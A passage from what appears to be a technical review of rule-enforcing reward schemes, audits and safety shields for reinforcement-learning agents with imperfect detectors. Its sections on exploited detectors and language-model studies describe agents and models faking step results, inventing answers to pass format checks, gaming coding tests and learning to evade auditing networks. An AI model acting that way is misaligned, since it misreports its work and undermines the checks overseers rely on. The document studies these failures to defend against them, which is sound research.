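The published method looks for the smallest punishment that works, which leaves no margin, so the punishment fails as soon as d − f drops below 1. In the party example with perfect detection, the smallest punishment that works is barely more than 2. In the bright hall, where the detectors are good, d − f is 0.85, so a punishment of 2 has a deterrent value of 2 × 0.85 = 1.7, and the robot brings the beer.

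If the error rates are the same everywhere and the norm concerns single steps, the authority can fix the problem simply by dividing the punishment by d − f. With the bright hall's rates, the punishment of 88.1 for cutting wood becomes about 104. False alarms then lower the agent's expected reward at every step where they can occur, so an obedient agent may hurry through those steps or avoid them.

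When error rates vary by place, the authority could put them into the model before solving the linear program, which would then return 13.3 for the dim corner. But the authority would need the detection and false-alarm rates for every situation, and if it knew those, it would already know where its blind spots were. Where d equals f, beer and lemonade would produce reported violations at the same rate, so the program could not find a punishment that makes the agent prefer lemonade.

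Finding every policy that is optimal for some set of punishments takes too much computation in large environments, so *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL* (Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler, 2026) uses a search instead. Its agents were trained to play Pac-Man under rules such as "never eat a ghost". For each set of rules, the program tried 100 combinations of punishments between 50 and 5,000, trained five agents with each, and scored the results on points and violations. The chosen punishment for eating a ghost was 1,637. Violations fell from about 3.7 per game to less than 0.01.

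A search handles bad detectors better. Eating a ghost earns 200 points, so on those points alone, a punishment of 1,637 would still deter with d − f as low as 0.12. More importantly, a search can find a sufficient punishment without using any error rates, as long as it counts actual violations. In the Pac-Man experiments, the punishments and the counts came from the same error-free labels. If an authority used one camera for both, each beer served in the dim corner would add only 0.2 to the count on average, and the search would barely detect the problem.

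Missed punishments can make violation the optimal policy, so that longer training makes the agent less obedient. Neufeld and colleagues acknowledge that a noisy labelling function can lead to "unwarranted or missed punishments", but leave the matter to future work. They expect slower learning and worse policies, which understates the effect of missed punishments.

Other agents were trained on images of the game, and some of these broke the rules more often, partly because frightened ghosts of different colours look almost alike. The bolt still had exact labels, so this didn't test faulty detection, but it suggests that a detector working from the same images would confuse the same ghosts.

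#### Putting violations first

An earlier method works regardless of the size of the punishment, according to Neufeld (2022) in *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance*. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) explains that an agent of this type learns the expected reward and the expected number of violations for every action. It keeps only the actions with the fewest expected violations, within a threshold, and picks the one with the highest expected reward.

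When the threshold is near zero, g no longer affects whether the agent obeys. In the dim corner, serving beer leads to 0.2 expected reports and serving lemonade leads to 0.05, so the robot serves lemonade however large the reward for beer. The condition for obedience weakens from r(d − f) > g to d > f.

False alarms become more of a problem, however, because an agent that puts avoiding reported violations strictly first will give up any amount of ordinary reward to avoid a small risk of a report. Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler give the example of a self-driving car whose highest norm is to avoid collisions, so it never leaves the garage. If driving could trigger a false alarm, even a car that could not collide with anything would stay parked. As with quantilisation, the agent's designer has to build in this strict priority, because the authority cannot impose it through rewards.

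### Exploited detectors in practice

None of the experiments described so far combined a profitable prohibited act with a detector that had a known blind spot. In most recorded cases of agents exploiting detectors, the agent earned reward for a duty it had not performed.

In the best-known case, from 2017, researchers trained a simulated robot hand to grasp objects, using the judgments of people who compared pairs of short video clips that showed the scene from a single angle. As Dharna and colleagues recount, the robot learned to place its hand between the camera and the object, so that it appeared to be holding the object. The researchers fixed this by adding visual cues that made depth easier to judge.

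This example resembles a restraining bolt with the rule "eventually *holding*", where the detector for *holding* is a person who cannot judge depth. That person's reports determined the reward, and training moved the hand to the one place where the reports were wrong. Unlike a restraining bolt, the example has no automaton, and it has no prohibition to violate.

In a more recent case in the catalogue, an agent learned to play *Pokémon Red*. To encourage exploration, its developer rewarded it for every screen that differed enough from all those it had seen. The agent left the first building and then stayed in one part of the starting town, where animated water, flowers and passers-by kept producing "new" screens. Raising the threshold for a new screen fixed the problem.

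A detector with a cut-off gave false alarms in one place, and the Pokémon agent went there and stayed. The party robot similarly earned its reward by waiting in a corridor, but the Pokémon agent could keep collecting reward without limit.

Dharna and colleagues also describe an agent that learned the game Doom inside a neural network trained to imitate the game. The agent found a way of moving that stopped the imitation monsters from shooting, even when a fireball had begun to form. Such a policy fails in the real game. An agent that trains under a restraining bolt with virtual sensors may similarly learn to exploit mistakes that only the virtual sensors make. This would at least be easier to notice, because the real sensors would detect the violations.

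Most of the catalogue's other reward failures come from badly chosen goals. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, for example, an agent circled a lagoon to hit the same targets repeatedly instead of finishing the race. The agent really did hit the targets, so a perfect detector would have changed nothing. The authors selected all 26 cases because they were surprising, so the catalogue shows that these failures happen but not how often.

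#### Skipped and faked steps

Two 2026 studies of language models give rates. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) gave 13 models multi-step tasks, such as processing data or searching log files, and recorded how often they took illegitimate shortcuts. The rates ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones have since replaced them.

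The percentages cover six kinds of shortcut. When tasks formed a chain, the most common kind was "sequence manipulation", which means skipping required steps or faking their results. In one run, a model had to prepare data, train a classifier and report its accuracy. The automatic check tested only whether the figures were plausible and a file existed, so the model made up the figures and submitted an empty file.

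This case is closer in structure to a restraining bolt than any other recorded case. The rule is a sequence, "a, then b, then c", and the checker relies on reports to track which steps have been done. The model reported a step it had not done. But Thaman was testing finished models, not training them, so they did not learn from the checker's mistakes. The models could also read files and sometimes the checking program, while a bolt's agent can learn about its detectors only by trial and error.

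Training seems to matter. DeepSeek-V3, which shares its basic architecture and initial training with R1-Zero but did not go through the same intensive reinforcement learning, took shortcuts at a rate of 0.6%. Other parts of the two models' later training also differ, so reinforcement learning may not account for the whole gap. The samples are also small. Each model attempted 40 separate tasks and another 140 grouped into 35 chains, and the reported rates would fit 1 shortcut in 180 tasks for DeepSeek-V3 and 25 for R1-Zero. If the rates do cover all 180 tasks, a model that scored zero could still have a true rate of up to about 1.7%.

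Closing off the shortcuts, for example by removing access to the grader's files, cut the rate by 5.7 percentage points, a relative reduction of 87.7%. This is like locking the dim corner in the party example, and it works only for shortcuts that someone has found.

*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) compared four pairs of models before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning. In every pair, the trained model exploited its instructions or its evaluation more often, by 32% to 170%. In one of the paper's eight settings, a model had to answer a list of questions, but the file for one question was empty. The model knew that any answer in the right format would pass the check. Models often made up an answer instead of reporting the empty file.

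That format check passes an invented answer as readily as a real one, so its d equals its f, and no reward attached to it could favour honest work. Part of the increase after training may reflect ability, however. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues note that in the harder settings the untrained models sometimes got too little done to have a chance to cheat.

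## Correcting the rewards and improving the detectors

An authority that knows how often its detectors err can adjust its rewards to account for the error rates. Otherwise, it has to decide how to count unclear readings, collect more evidence, or train better detectors. These remedies address different kinds of error, and some do not work at all when a detector has a blind spot.

### Payments that are right on average

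Wang, Liu and Li (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards*, worked out how to correct a reward that is sometimes misreported. For a restraining bolt, take a single serving. The bolt pays x if the detectors report that the robot kept the rule and y if they report a violation. As before, d is the probability of a report when the robot brings a minor beer, and f is the probability when it brings lemonade. The authority wants obeying to earn r on average and violating to earn nothing:

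(1 − f)x + f·y = r

(1 − d)x + d·y = 0.

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives x − y = r/(d − f), and the solution is

x = r·d/(d − f), y = −r·(1 − d)/(d − f).

In the bright hall, where d = 0.9 and f = 0.05, the full correction turns a stake of 10 into a reward of 10.59 for "kept" and a penalty of 1.18 for "broken". An obedient robot then averages 0.95 × 10.59 − 0.05 × 1.18 = 10. A disobedient one averages 0.1 × 10.59 − 0.9 × 1.18 = 0, plus whatever it gains from the beer. Dividing a punishment by d − f, as in the previous section, restores only the gap between these averages. The full correction also compensates the obedient robot for false alarms, so it has no reason to avoid legal acts that might set one off.

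Wang and colleagues allow any number of reward levels. A confusion matrix C gives the probability that each true level appears as each observed level, and the corrected rewards are C⁻¹R, where R lists the true levels. They prove that Q-learning with these corrected rewards converges to the best policy for the true rewards. *The Distributional Reward Critic Framework for Reinforcement Learning Under Perturbed Rewards* (2024) uses a similar matrix for continuous rewards, which a bolt would need if it based its rewards on a belief.

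The correction worked well in simple simulated tasks. In CartPole, the agent balances a pole on a cart for up to 200 points. At a noise level of 70%, one deep Q-learning agent scored 17 without correction and 186 after correction with the known error rates. On five Atari games at 30% noise, correction with known rates raised every score. Results with estimated rates were less consistent, and in Seaquest the agent scored 262 points, compared with 409 without correction.

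#### Error rates that vary by place

All this assumes that the authority uses the right d and f. In the dim corner, d is only 0.2. The table shows what the robot earns there, including its gain of 2 for the beer, when the authority bases its correction on different values of d and f. The average comes from the recordings in which 90% of servings took place in the hall.

| Detection rate used in the correction | Payment for "kept" | Payment for "broken" | Lemonade in the corner | Beer in the corner |
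|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 10 | 0 | 9.5 | **10** |
| The hall's, 0.9 | 10.59 | −1.18 | 10 | **10.24** |
| The average, 0.83 | 10.64 | −2.18 | 10 | **10.08** |
| The corner's, 0.2 | 13.33 | −53.33 | 10 | 2 |

The robot still brings beer under the first three. The hall's correction has one benefit. It makes lemonade in the hall worth 10, so a robot that loses 0.3 by travelling to the corner no longer gains by going there. If the robot is in the corner anyway, it still breaks the rule.

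An appendix by Wang and colleagues covers error rates that differ between states. Using a separate matrix for each state keeps the rewards correct on average, but the learner may need far more experience. Their bound on the experience needed grows with the value of 1/(d − f)² in the worst state. This value is about 1.4 in the hall and 44 in the corner. Learning can take longer in the corner because the large charge makes rewards vary more. An obedient robot there loses 53 on one serving in twenty, so its reward has a standard deviation of 14.5 around an average of 10. If d equals f, the formula divides by zero.

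The correction also needs the corner's error rates. Wang and colleagues estimate such rates by majority vote. For each state and action, the program takes the most frequent reward as the true one and treats the others as errors. The camera misses 80% of the beers in the corner, so the program would count serving beer there as obeying the rule and the 20% of correct reports as false alarms. The correction would then offset the penalties the robot receives when it is caught. Wang and colleagues report good CartPole scores with estimated rates even at 70% noise, but it is hard to see how a majority vote alone could achieve that.

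#### Verdicts on a whole evening

Because false alarms add up over an evening, no single pair of rewards at closing time is right for both a robot that serves one beer and a robot that serves twenty. The correction also doesn't change the automaton state. After a false alarm, the robot still sees BROKEN and will receive y whatever it does for the rest of the evening. The correction therefore fits normative restraining bolts better, because they punish each reported violation separately.

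### What an unclear reading counts as

A blurred picture of a glass may be inconclusive, but the automaton must still either change state or stay in its current one. Verma and colleagues' bolt treats any score below 0.5 as absence, which helps the agent under a prohibition and hurts it under a duty.

If the authority had only to judge a single past event, it could weigh the costs. Let A be the cost of punishing an obedient robot, M the cost of letting a violation pass, and p the probability of a violation. Presuming a violation is cheaper when

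p > A/(A + M).

If a missed violation is nine times as bad as a false accusation, the probability threshold for reporting a violation is 10%. *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025) also recommends choosing a threshold according to how bad each kind of error is. Its detectors flag episodes in which an agent exploits a flaw in its reward. Raising their confidence threshold from 0.6 to 0.8 would increase the share of flags that are correct from 78% to 85–90%, but reduce the share of exploits caught from 82% to 65–70%.

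However, a learning agent adapts to the presumption. Suppose 85% of the readings in the corner are unclear whatever the robot serves, and the rest are correct. Suppose also that the stake is 10 and beer earns 2 more than lemonade.

| An unclear reading counts as | d | f | Lemonade in the corner | Beer in the corner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | 0.15 | 0 | 10 | 10.5 |
| Half kept, so the robot gets half the stake | | | 5.75 | 6.25 |
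| Broken | 1 | 0.85 | 1.5 | 2 |

Beer is worth 0.5 more than lemonade in every row. An unclear reading carries no information about the drink, so the presumption raises or lowers d and f by the same amount, and d − f stays at 0.15.

The presumption does affect where the robot goes. Lemonade in the hall is worth 9.5. If unclear readings count as compliance, beer in the corner is worth 10.2 after accounting for the walk, and the robot takes the minors' drinks there. If they count as violations, it stays in the hall. But counting them as violations disadvantages guests who sit in the corner. A robot that serves them loses most of its stake even when it obeys, and after one unclear reading it is in BROKEN, where it has nothing left to lose.

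Presuming a violation has a stronger effect when the robot controls how clear the reading is. Suppose it can get a correct reading by holding the glass under a lamp, which reduces its reward by 0.5. Lemonade shown under the lamp is then worth 9.5 and beer at most 2, so the robot serves lemonade and uses the lamp. Presuming compliance instead gives the robot a reason to obscure the reading, because it keeps the whole stake and earns 12 if it covers the lens while serving beer. An authority should therefore require the agent to prove compliance where that is easy, and has to provide the evidence itself where the agent cannot.

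### Paying to look again

*Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2023) presents a method by Ghasemi and colleagues for a robot with a temporal-logic task in a partly known environment. The robot plans its observations and movements together, accounting for its uncertainty about which facts hold where, and the method gives a guarantee on the probability of completing the task. Accurate information benefits this robot because its success depends on the actual state of the environment. A restraining bolt rewards the agent according to sensor reports, so another reading benefits the agent only if the result is likely to be favourable. The authority therefore has to decide when to take another reading.

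Suppose the camera looks twice at each serving in the corner, and a report from either look counts as a violation. If the errors are independent, the detection rate rises to 1 − 0.8² = 0.36 and the false-alarm rate to 1 − 0.95² ≈ 0.10. The expected loss from violating is then 10 × 0.26 = 2.6, up from 1.5, which outweighs a gain of 2. But if the camera makes the same mistake both times, the second look adds nothing and the robot goes on serving beer. The second look has to differ from the first in something that affects the error, such as the angle or the light.

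In the hall, a second look is more useful against false alarms. The authority can order one after each report of a violation, and count the violation only if the second look confirms it. If the errors are independent, false alarms fall from 5% to 0.25%, and detection falls from 90% to 81%. The robot still loses 8.1 on average when it commits a violation, and an obedient robot now keeps nearly all of its stake. The camera looks again at only one obedient serving in twenty.

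New observations can also make what the agent has learned out of date. In *Joint Learning of Reward Machines and Policies* (2022), the program estimates which labels hold where and updates this estimate during every episode. When the estimate differs enough from the one used for learning, the program discards the reward machine, the stored episodes and the learned action values, and starts again. A bolt's automaton would still be valid after such a change because the authority wrote it. The agent's action values would need resetting, but an authority that did not build the agent cannot reset them. If the authority installs a lamp in the corner, the robot will keep bringing beer there until new experience outweighs the old.

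### Random audits

An accurate sensor may be too slow or expensive for every serving. A person could take a sip from the glass, for example. The authority can still check a random share of servings, α, and let the result override the camera. An audited violation is always caught and an audited lemonade never causes a false alarm, so the difference between the two rates becomes

α + (1 − α)(d − f).

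In the dim corner, this is 0.15 + 0.85α. Obeying pays when 10 × (0.15 + 0.85α) > 2, so

α > 0.05/0.85 ≈ 5.9%.

Auditing about 6% of the opportunities therefore makes obeying more rewarding than disobeying at the original stake. Without audits, the authority had to raise the stake to 13.3, which also raised the obedient robot's losses from false alarms. Audits slightly reduce those losses.

| Place | d − f without audits | Smallest share to audit |
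|---|---|---|
| Bright hall | 0.85 | None |
| Dim corner | 0.15 | 5.9% |
| Completely dark room | 0 | 20% |

The authority has to check only one serving in five, even where the camera is useless. Checking servings is the only remedy so far that works there.

At the bare minimum audit rate of 6%, lemonade is worth only 0.01 more than beer, so the robot would need a very large number of tries to learn the difference. At 15%, lemonade is worth about 0.8 more. The calculation covers only one opportunity. If a single stake has to last a whole evening, the authority has to audit more often.

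Another option is to audit rarely and add a fine for violations that the audits find. If the audits are accurate, an obedient robot never receives this fine. With audits at 1% of servings, an extra fine of about 42 makes obedience more rewarding than violation in the corner. However, the robot receives this fine only once in every hundred violations, so it may serve beer for a long time before it learns about the fine.

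The robot must not be able to predict an audit. If the taster walks over before the robot serves, the robot's features include the taster's position, and it can learn to serve lemonade only when someone is near. Choosing which servings to audit after they have been served avoids this, provided some evidence remains, such as the dregs in the glass. The audit must also not share the camera's weakness.

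Audits also measure the detectors' accuracy in the places where the robot goes. If the robot serves 1,000 beers to minors in the corner, a 6% audit will find about 60 violations, of which the camera reported only about 12. The authority learns that the camera misses most violations there, and it gains about 60 correctly labelled pictures from the corner.

### Tests for exploited rewards

An authority can also look for blind spots before the robot finds them. It can repeat one act under conditions that shouldn't affect the detector's output, such as handing over the same beer in the hall and in the corner, or in a pint glass and in a paper cup. If the detector reports the act more often under one condition than another, the authority has found a weakness. This test covers only the conditions someone thought to vary, so the authority also needs to examine what the trained robot does.

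Shihab and colleagues tested automatic detectors of reward exploitation in a study posted in July 2025 and revised in January 2026 under the title *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*. The 2025 version covers 15,247 episodes from 15 simulated worlds, including Atari games and simulated robots, with five learning algorithms. Three experts labelled 2,156 of the episodes and found that the agent was exploiting its reward in 21.3% of them. Six detectors looked for different signs of exploitation, such as impossible scores or unusual sequences of actions. Together they caught 81.7% of the exploits, and 78.4% of their flags were correct. These figures imply a false-alarm rate of about 6%.

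This is nearly as good as the camera in the bright hall, but an authority would find it hard to copy because two of the six detectors compare the reward the agent receives with a separate measure of the true objective. Removing either of these two lowered the F1 score from 0.80 to 0.76, while removing any of the others lowered it by at most 0.013. A bolt's authority doesn't have such a measure for every episode, and if it did, it could base the rewards on that measure.

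Shihab and colleagues also tested ways to reduce the exploits. A combination of methods made the exploits 54.6% less frequent, but the agents' performance fell by 9.1%. They expect a worse trade-off in real use, partly because agents may learn to evade the detectors.

### Detectors updated during training

Two 2026 studies of language models tested what happens when the evaluator changes in response to the agent. Both use a reward model, a neural network trained to predict which of two replies people would prefer. Its score is the agent's reward, so its mistakes affect the agent in the same way as a bolt's detection errors, although neither study uses an automaton.

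In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained one model to reply to counselling patients and another to write stories. When they trained on the reward model alone, about 60% of the counselling replies came to start with "Okay", and almost every story contained the word "galactic".

Their method, Dynalize, adds penalties as such habits appear. Every five training steps, a separate language model reads 32 recent replies with their scores and may describe one undesirable habit that the reward model seems to reward. A smaller model then checks every new reply for the listed habits, and each one it finds lowers the agent's reward by 0.5. The program drops a penalty once no reply triggers it. The table gives scores on external benchmarks, which stand in for true compliance.

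| Training reward | Counselling, best | Counselling, final | Stories, best | Stories, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 3.69 | 3.37 | 58.9 | 54.8 |
| With evolving penalties | 3.92 | 3.80 | 62.1 | 60.5 |

The penalties raised quality and slowed its later decline, but did not stop it. They also came only after problems had appeared, so the share of replies starting with "Okay" grew just as it had without penalties until a penalty covering it took effect. For a restraining bolt, this would mean a period of undetected violations before each repair.

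Baldo and colleagues then tried to repair the reward model itself. They paired good counselling replies with replies that showed the known habits, added about 15,000 of these pairs to the original 30,000, and retrained the model. When they trained a new agent on it, the benchmark score again rose and then fell while the reward kept rising. The new agent's habits were mostly different from the earlier ones. The reward model's test accuracy hardly changed (78.5% before retraining, 78.6% after) and did not reveal either set of weaknesses.

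In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) searched for exploits in advance. They trained a "Hacker" model to get high scores from a fixed reward model while evading a second network, the "Auditor", which learned to recognise the Hacker's replies from the reward model's internal activations. They then trained the agent as usual, but multiplied its reward by a factor that fell towards zero when the Auditor flagged a likely exploit. A bolt's authority could do the same, since it owns its detectors and can read their activations.

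They compared this with retraining the reward model once on the Hacker's replies. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B, a 2024 model:

| Behaviour | Before reward training | Original reward model | Retrained reward model | With the Auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives in when a user disputes a correct answer | 34.1% | 67.6% | 43.1% | 36.4% |
| Average length of a summary, in tokens | 142 | 341 | 184 | 157 |
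| Games the tests instead of solving a coding problem | 3.8% | 56.9% | 32.3% | **18.4%** |

The Auditor's advantage over the retrained reward model more likely comes from reading the activations, or from its long contest with the Hacker, than from its continuous checking, which Beigi and colleagues credit. They call the retrained reward model a one-time fix that an agent can eventually get around, but the Auditor, though it checked every reply, was no longer learning from the agent either. The agent still gamed the coding tests almost five times as often as before reward training, and an Auditor trained on one of the other two behaviours was little better than chance at recognising this gaming.

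Suppressing rewards beyond a certain strength continued to reduce exploits, but it also began to reduce good behaviour because of the Auditor's uncertainty about honest replies.

### Whether a repair closes a blind spot or moves it

In the counselling experiment, retraining moved the problem elsewhere without solving it. That result comes from one round of retraining on one task, and there are far more ways to write a reply that a reward model overrates than there are ways for a robot to serve a drink. An authority using a restraining bolt may do better, because it only has to fix the blind spots where the agent gets more reward by violating a rule than by obeying it.

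Suppose the camera works poorly in three places, with d − f of 0.15, 0.18 and 0.25. With a stake of 10 and a gain of 2, beer is worth 0.5 more to the robot than lemonade at the first place and 0.2 more at the second, but 0.5 less at the third. Adding a lamp at the first place moves the violations to the second, where the robot gains less from them. After a lamp is added there too, the robot obeys everywhere, although the camera still works poorly at the third place.

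This works only if a repair makes nothing else worse. Adding a lamp to one dark corner doesn't change the others. Retraining a classifier changes weights that it uses for every picture, so it can create new mistakes in places that used to be safe. Retraining also can't recover information that the picture never contained. It can help with errors such as mistaking beer in a paper cup for a soft drink, when the beer itself is visible. The old detector can't supply the correct labels that retraining needs, but audits can, and so can the saved episodes in which Pannacci and colleagues' detector and the true reward disagreed.

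A quiet period after a repair is weak evidence that the camera has no other blind spots. The number of tries needed to tell two actions apart grows with the inverse square of the difference in their value, so the robot needs about six times as long to discover a gain of 0.2 as a gain of 0.5. Later blind spots therefore take longer to show up, and the authority has to keep auditing after the camera stops reporting violations. Even 300 random audits with no violations are compatible with a true violation rate of up to about 1%.

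## Blocking actions when perception is uncertain

Rewards, fines and audits all come after the robot has handed over the beer. A shield acts earlier, removing every action that fails a safety test and leaving the agent to choose among the rest. How much the agent would gain from a forbidden act then no longer matters, provided the detectors recognise the act in time.

### What a shield needs

A restraining bolt only changes rewards, so it guarantees no safety, as Varricchione, Alechina and colleagues point out in *Preemptive Restraining Bolts*. Their alternative, called a mask, attaches a condition to each action, and the agent may take the action only while the condition holds. At the party, the robot may serve a guest only if one of these is true:

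- The robot is holding a snack and the guest has not had one.
- The robot is holding a drink, the guest has not had one, and either the guest is not a minor or the drink is not alcoholic.

Like the bolt's rules, the conditions use the authority's own fluents. In a simulated party where the fluents were correct, the robot learned faster with a mask than with a bolt, probably because it spent no time trying forbidden servings.

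A mask needs no model of the world, but whoever writes it has to anticipate what each action could lead to. *Pure-Past Action Masking*, by Varricchione, Alechina and colleagues, gives the example of a 100-litre water tank that must not fill up. Once opened, the valve has to stay open for three seconds, and the water can rise by 2 litres a second. The mask therefore allows opening the valve only at 93 litres or less, so that the water reaches at most 93 + 3 × 2 = 99 litres.

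A full shield computes such limits automatically. It combines the rule's automaton with a model of how the world changes, and allows only actions after which the agent can still avoid breaking the rule, whatever happens next. This model is the main thing a shield needs that a bolt doesn't. The authority also needs control over the robot's actions, and its detectors must identify the guest before the robot hands over the glass.

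With faulty detectors, a mask blocks a forbidden serving only when the detectors catch it. The robot loses no reward when it is blocked, so it can try again. If errors are independent between tries, a robot whose detector catches 90% of minors can serve beer to a minor within seven tries more than half the time.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields* (2023) uses the detectors' probabilities directly. Its shield makes risky actions less likely instead of removing them. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (2026) gives the formula as

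π⁺(a | s) = P(safe | s, a) · π(a | s) / Σ P(safe | s, a′) · π(a′ | s),

where π is the agent's own policy, π⁺ is the shielded one, and the sum runs over all actions a′. Suppose serving beer is safe with probability 0.2 and serving lemonade is always safe. A robot that picks beer 90% of the time then serves it 64% of the time. But if it learns to pick beer 99% of the time, it serves it 95% of the time. An agent that gains from beer can thus largely cancel the shield's effect. The two constructions below use fixed cut-offs, which an agent cannot overcome in this way.

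### Conformal shielding

*Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, 2025) starts from a shield for an agent that sees the true state. For every state s and action a, a program computes σ(s, a), the probability of reaching an unsafe state within n steps if the agent takes that action and then acts as safely as possible. The shield allows action a if σ(s, a) is at most a limit λ.

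Their case study is an aeroplane that follows the centre line of a taxiway by camera. It has five possible positions and three headings, which makes 15 states, and can go straight, left or right. A neural network estimates the state from each image. Conformal prediction turns this single estimate into a set of possible states that contains the true one with a chosen probability, say 95%. The simplest version works as follows:

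1. Take calibration images whose true states are known and which the network did not train on. The case study set aside 15% of its 5,500 images, or 825.
2. Give each image a score, which is 1 minus the probability that the network assigned to the true state.
3. Sort the scores and take the 785th smallest as the cut-off, because 826 × 0.95 = 784.7.
4. For a new image, put every state with a score up to the cut-off into the set. With a cut-off of 0.8, this means every state to which the network gives a probability of at least 0.2.

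If the new image comes from the same source as the calibration images, the score of its true state is equally likely to take any of the 826 places in the ranking, so the probability that it is among the lowest 785 is 785/826, just over 95%.

The shield allows an action only if it is safe enough in every state in the set. Suppose the set contains both "far left, heading left", where only a right turn is safe, and "far right, heading right", where only a left turn is safe. The shield then blocks every action the aeroplane could take.

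#### The local guarantee

Scarbro and colleagues want any action that the shield allows to satisfy

P[σ(s, a) ≤ λ] ≥ 1 − α,

where α is the error rate of the sets, here 5%. Their abstract describes the shield as "resulting in local safety", but the theory section presents this inequality as a goal and leaves the proof to future work. The 95% applies to images like those in the calibration data, which came from random placements on the taxiway. A shielded aeroplane sees the images that its own actions lead to. The authors suggest running the shielded agent, calibrating again on what it sees, and repeating, but they did not test this. The guarantee would also be optimistic, because σ assumes perfect perception after the current action.

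If an agent with perfect perception starts in a safe state and never gets stuck, its probability of reaching an unsafe state within n′ steps is provably at most 1 − (1 − λ)^n′. With the strictest limit in the case study, λ = 0.1, this bound is 96% over 30 steps, so it rules out very little.

In the case study, the shield generally reduced failures compared with one that trusted the network's single estimate. With 95% sets, the aeroplane also completed more runs. With 99% and 99.5% sets, it failed less often but completed fewer runs than with the simple shield, because it often got stuck.

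### Interval POMDP shielding

A conformal set depends only on the latest image. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro and Mangal, 2026) uses the whole history of reports and actions. It assumes that the authority knows exactly how the world changes but has to estimate the detectors' error rates from labelled data, with a range for each rate instead of a single value.

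Suppose a detector detects 180 of 200 minors in labelled pictures. The Clopper–Pearson interval, a standard range for a proportion, puts its true sensitivity between about 0.85 and 0.94 with 95% confidence. If the true sensitivity were at the lower end, the chance of detecting 180 or more would be only 2.5%. If it were at the upper end, the chance of detecting 180 or fewer would also be 2.5%. With only ten pictures of minors and no errors, the miss rate could still be as high as 31%. The shield is therefore more cautious about states for which it has little data.

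An interval POMDP is a POMDP that gives a range for each observation probability instead of an exact value, so many beliefs about the true state are compatible with the same history. Tracking this set of beliefs exactly soon becomes impractical because the number of its corners can grow exponentially. Scarbro and Mangal instead store a lowest and a highest probability for each state. After each report, they use linear programs to compute new bounds that are guaranteed to contain all the compatible beliefs.

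For each action, the shield then takes the least favourable belief within the bounds and calculates the probability that a shield with perfect perception would allow that action. The agent may take the action if this probability is at least a threshold β.

#### A two-state example

The paper has a numerical example that fits the party. A guest is an adult or a minor, and the shield's probability b for "adult" lies between 0.4 and 0.6. The detector now reports an adult. It does so with probability 0.7 to 0.9 for a real adult (w_A) and 0.2 to 0.4 for a minor (w_M). By Bayes' rule,

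b′ = b · w_A / [b · w_A + (1 − b) · w_M].

| | b | w_A | w_M | New probability of "adult" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least favourable | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.54 |
| Middle of each range | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.73 |
| Most favourable | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.87 |

Beer is safe only for an adult. With β = 0.6, the shield blocks it because 0.54 is below this threshold. A shield that tracked a single belief computed from the middle values would allow it.

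#### The finite-horizon guarantee

If the true error rates lie within their ranges, every allowed action is one that the perfect-perception shield would also allow, with probability at least β. Suppose such an action keeps the agent in the safe set with probability at least γ. Then, with probability at least Λ over the labelled data,

P(safe for H steps) ≥ (βγ)^H.

Λ is the confidence that all the ranges are right at once. Scarbro and Mangal calculate it by subtracting the sum of the individual ranges' error probabilities from 1. Their experiments use a 5% error level. TaxiNet, their version of the taxiing task, has 16 states and 16 possible reports, and so 256 ranges. If the 5% applies to each range separately, the error probabilities add up to 12.8, and subtracting that from 1 gives a negative number, which guarantees nothing. For a Λ of 95%, each range would need an error probability of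 about 0.02%.

The bound also shrinks quickly as runs get longer. With β = 0.95 and γ = 1, it guarantees safety in only 36% of 20-step runs. To guarantee 95%, β would have to be about 0.997.

### Failures and stuck runs

Scarbro and Mangal compared five shields on four simulated tasks, with 200 runs for each setting. One shield uses only the latest report. Another, from *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022), tracks which states are possible but not how likely they are. The other three track, respectively, a single belief, a sample of possible beliefs, and the full bounds. In Obstacle, the agent crosses a grid of 49 cells, but its sensor can give only three different reports. The table gives the share of runs that failed, got stuck or finished safely, with each shield at the threshold that produced the fewest failures.

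| Shield | TaxiNet: failed / stuck / finished | Obstacle: failed / stuck / finished |
|---|---|---|
| Latest report | 8.5% / 91.5% / 0% | 1% / 99% / 0% |
| Possible states | 9% / 91% / 0% | 1% / 99% / 0% |
| Single belief | 35.5% / 15.5% / 49% | 16% / 52.5% / 31.5% |
| Sampled beliefs | 26.5% / 26.5% / 47% | 8.5% / 86% / 5.5% |
| Full bounds | 25.5% / 21.5% / 53% | 5.5% / 80.5% / 14% |

On Obstacle, the full bounds prevented failures largely by stopping the agent. Among runs that did not get stuck, 28% failed with the full bounds and 34% with a single belief. At the thresholds that let the most runs finish, more runs finished with the single belief than with the full bounds (63% against 53% on TaxiNet, and 42% against 31% on Obstacle).

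The TaxiNet failure rate of 25.5% is probably somewhat optimistic, because the authors chose the best of nine thresholds using the same runs they report. At the stricter threshold of 0.95, the same shield failed in 34% of runs, which is still well within the guarantee of at most 64%.

The full bounds took too long to compute on the two larger tasks. In CartPole, where the reports nearly identify the state, the agent finished at least 98% of runs with every other shield. In Refuel, a grid with limited fuel, it finished 97% of runs and failed in 3% with the simplest shield, but finished at most 62% with the shield that used a single belief.

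Scarbro and Mangal also tested conformal shielding, using the simulated taxiing images from 2025. With 99.5% prediction sets, 12.5% of runs failed, 85.5% got stuck and 2% finished. With 95% sets, none got stuck but 75% failed. With the full bounds at their best threshold, 32% failed, 46% got stuck and 22% finished.

### Agents that learn around a shield

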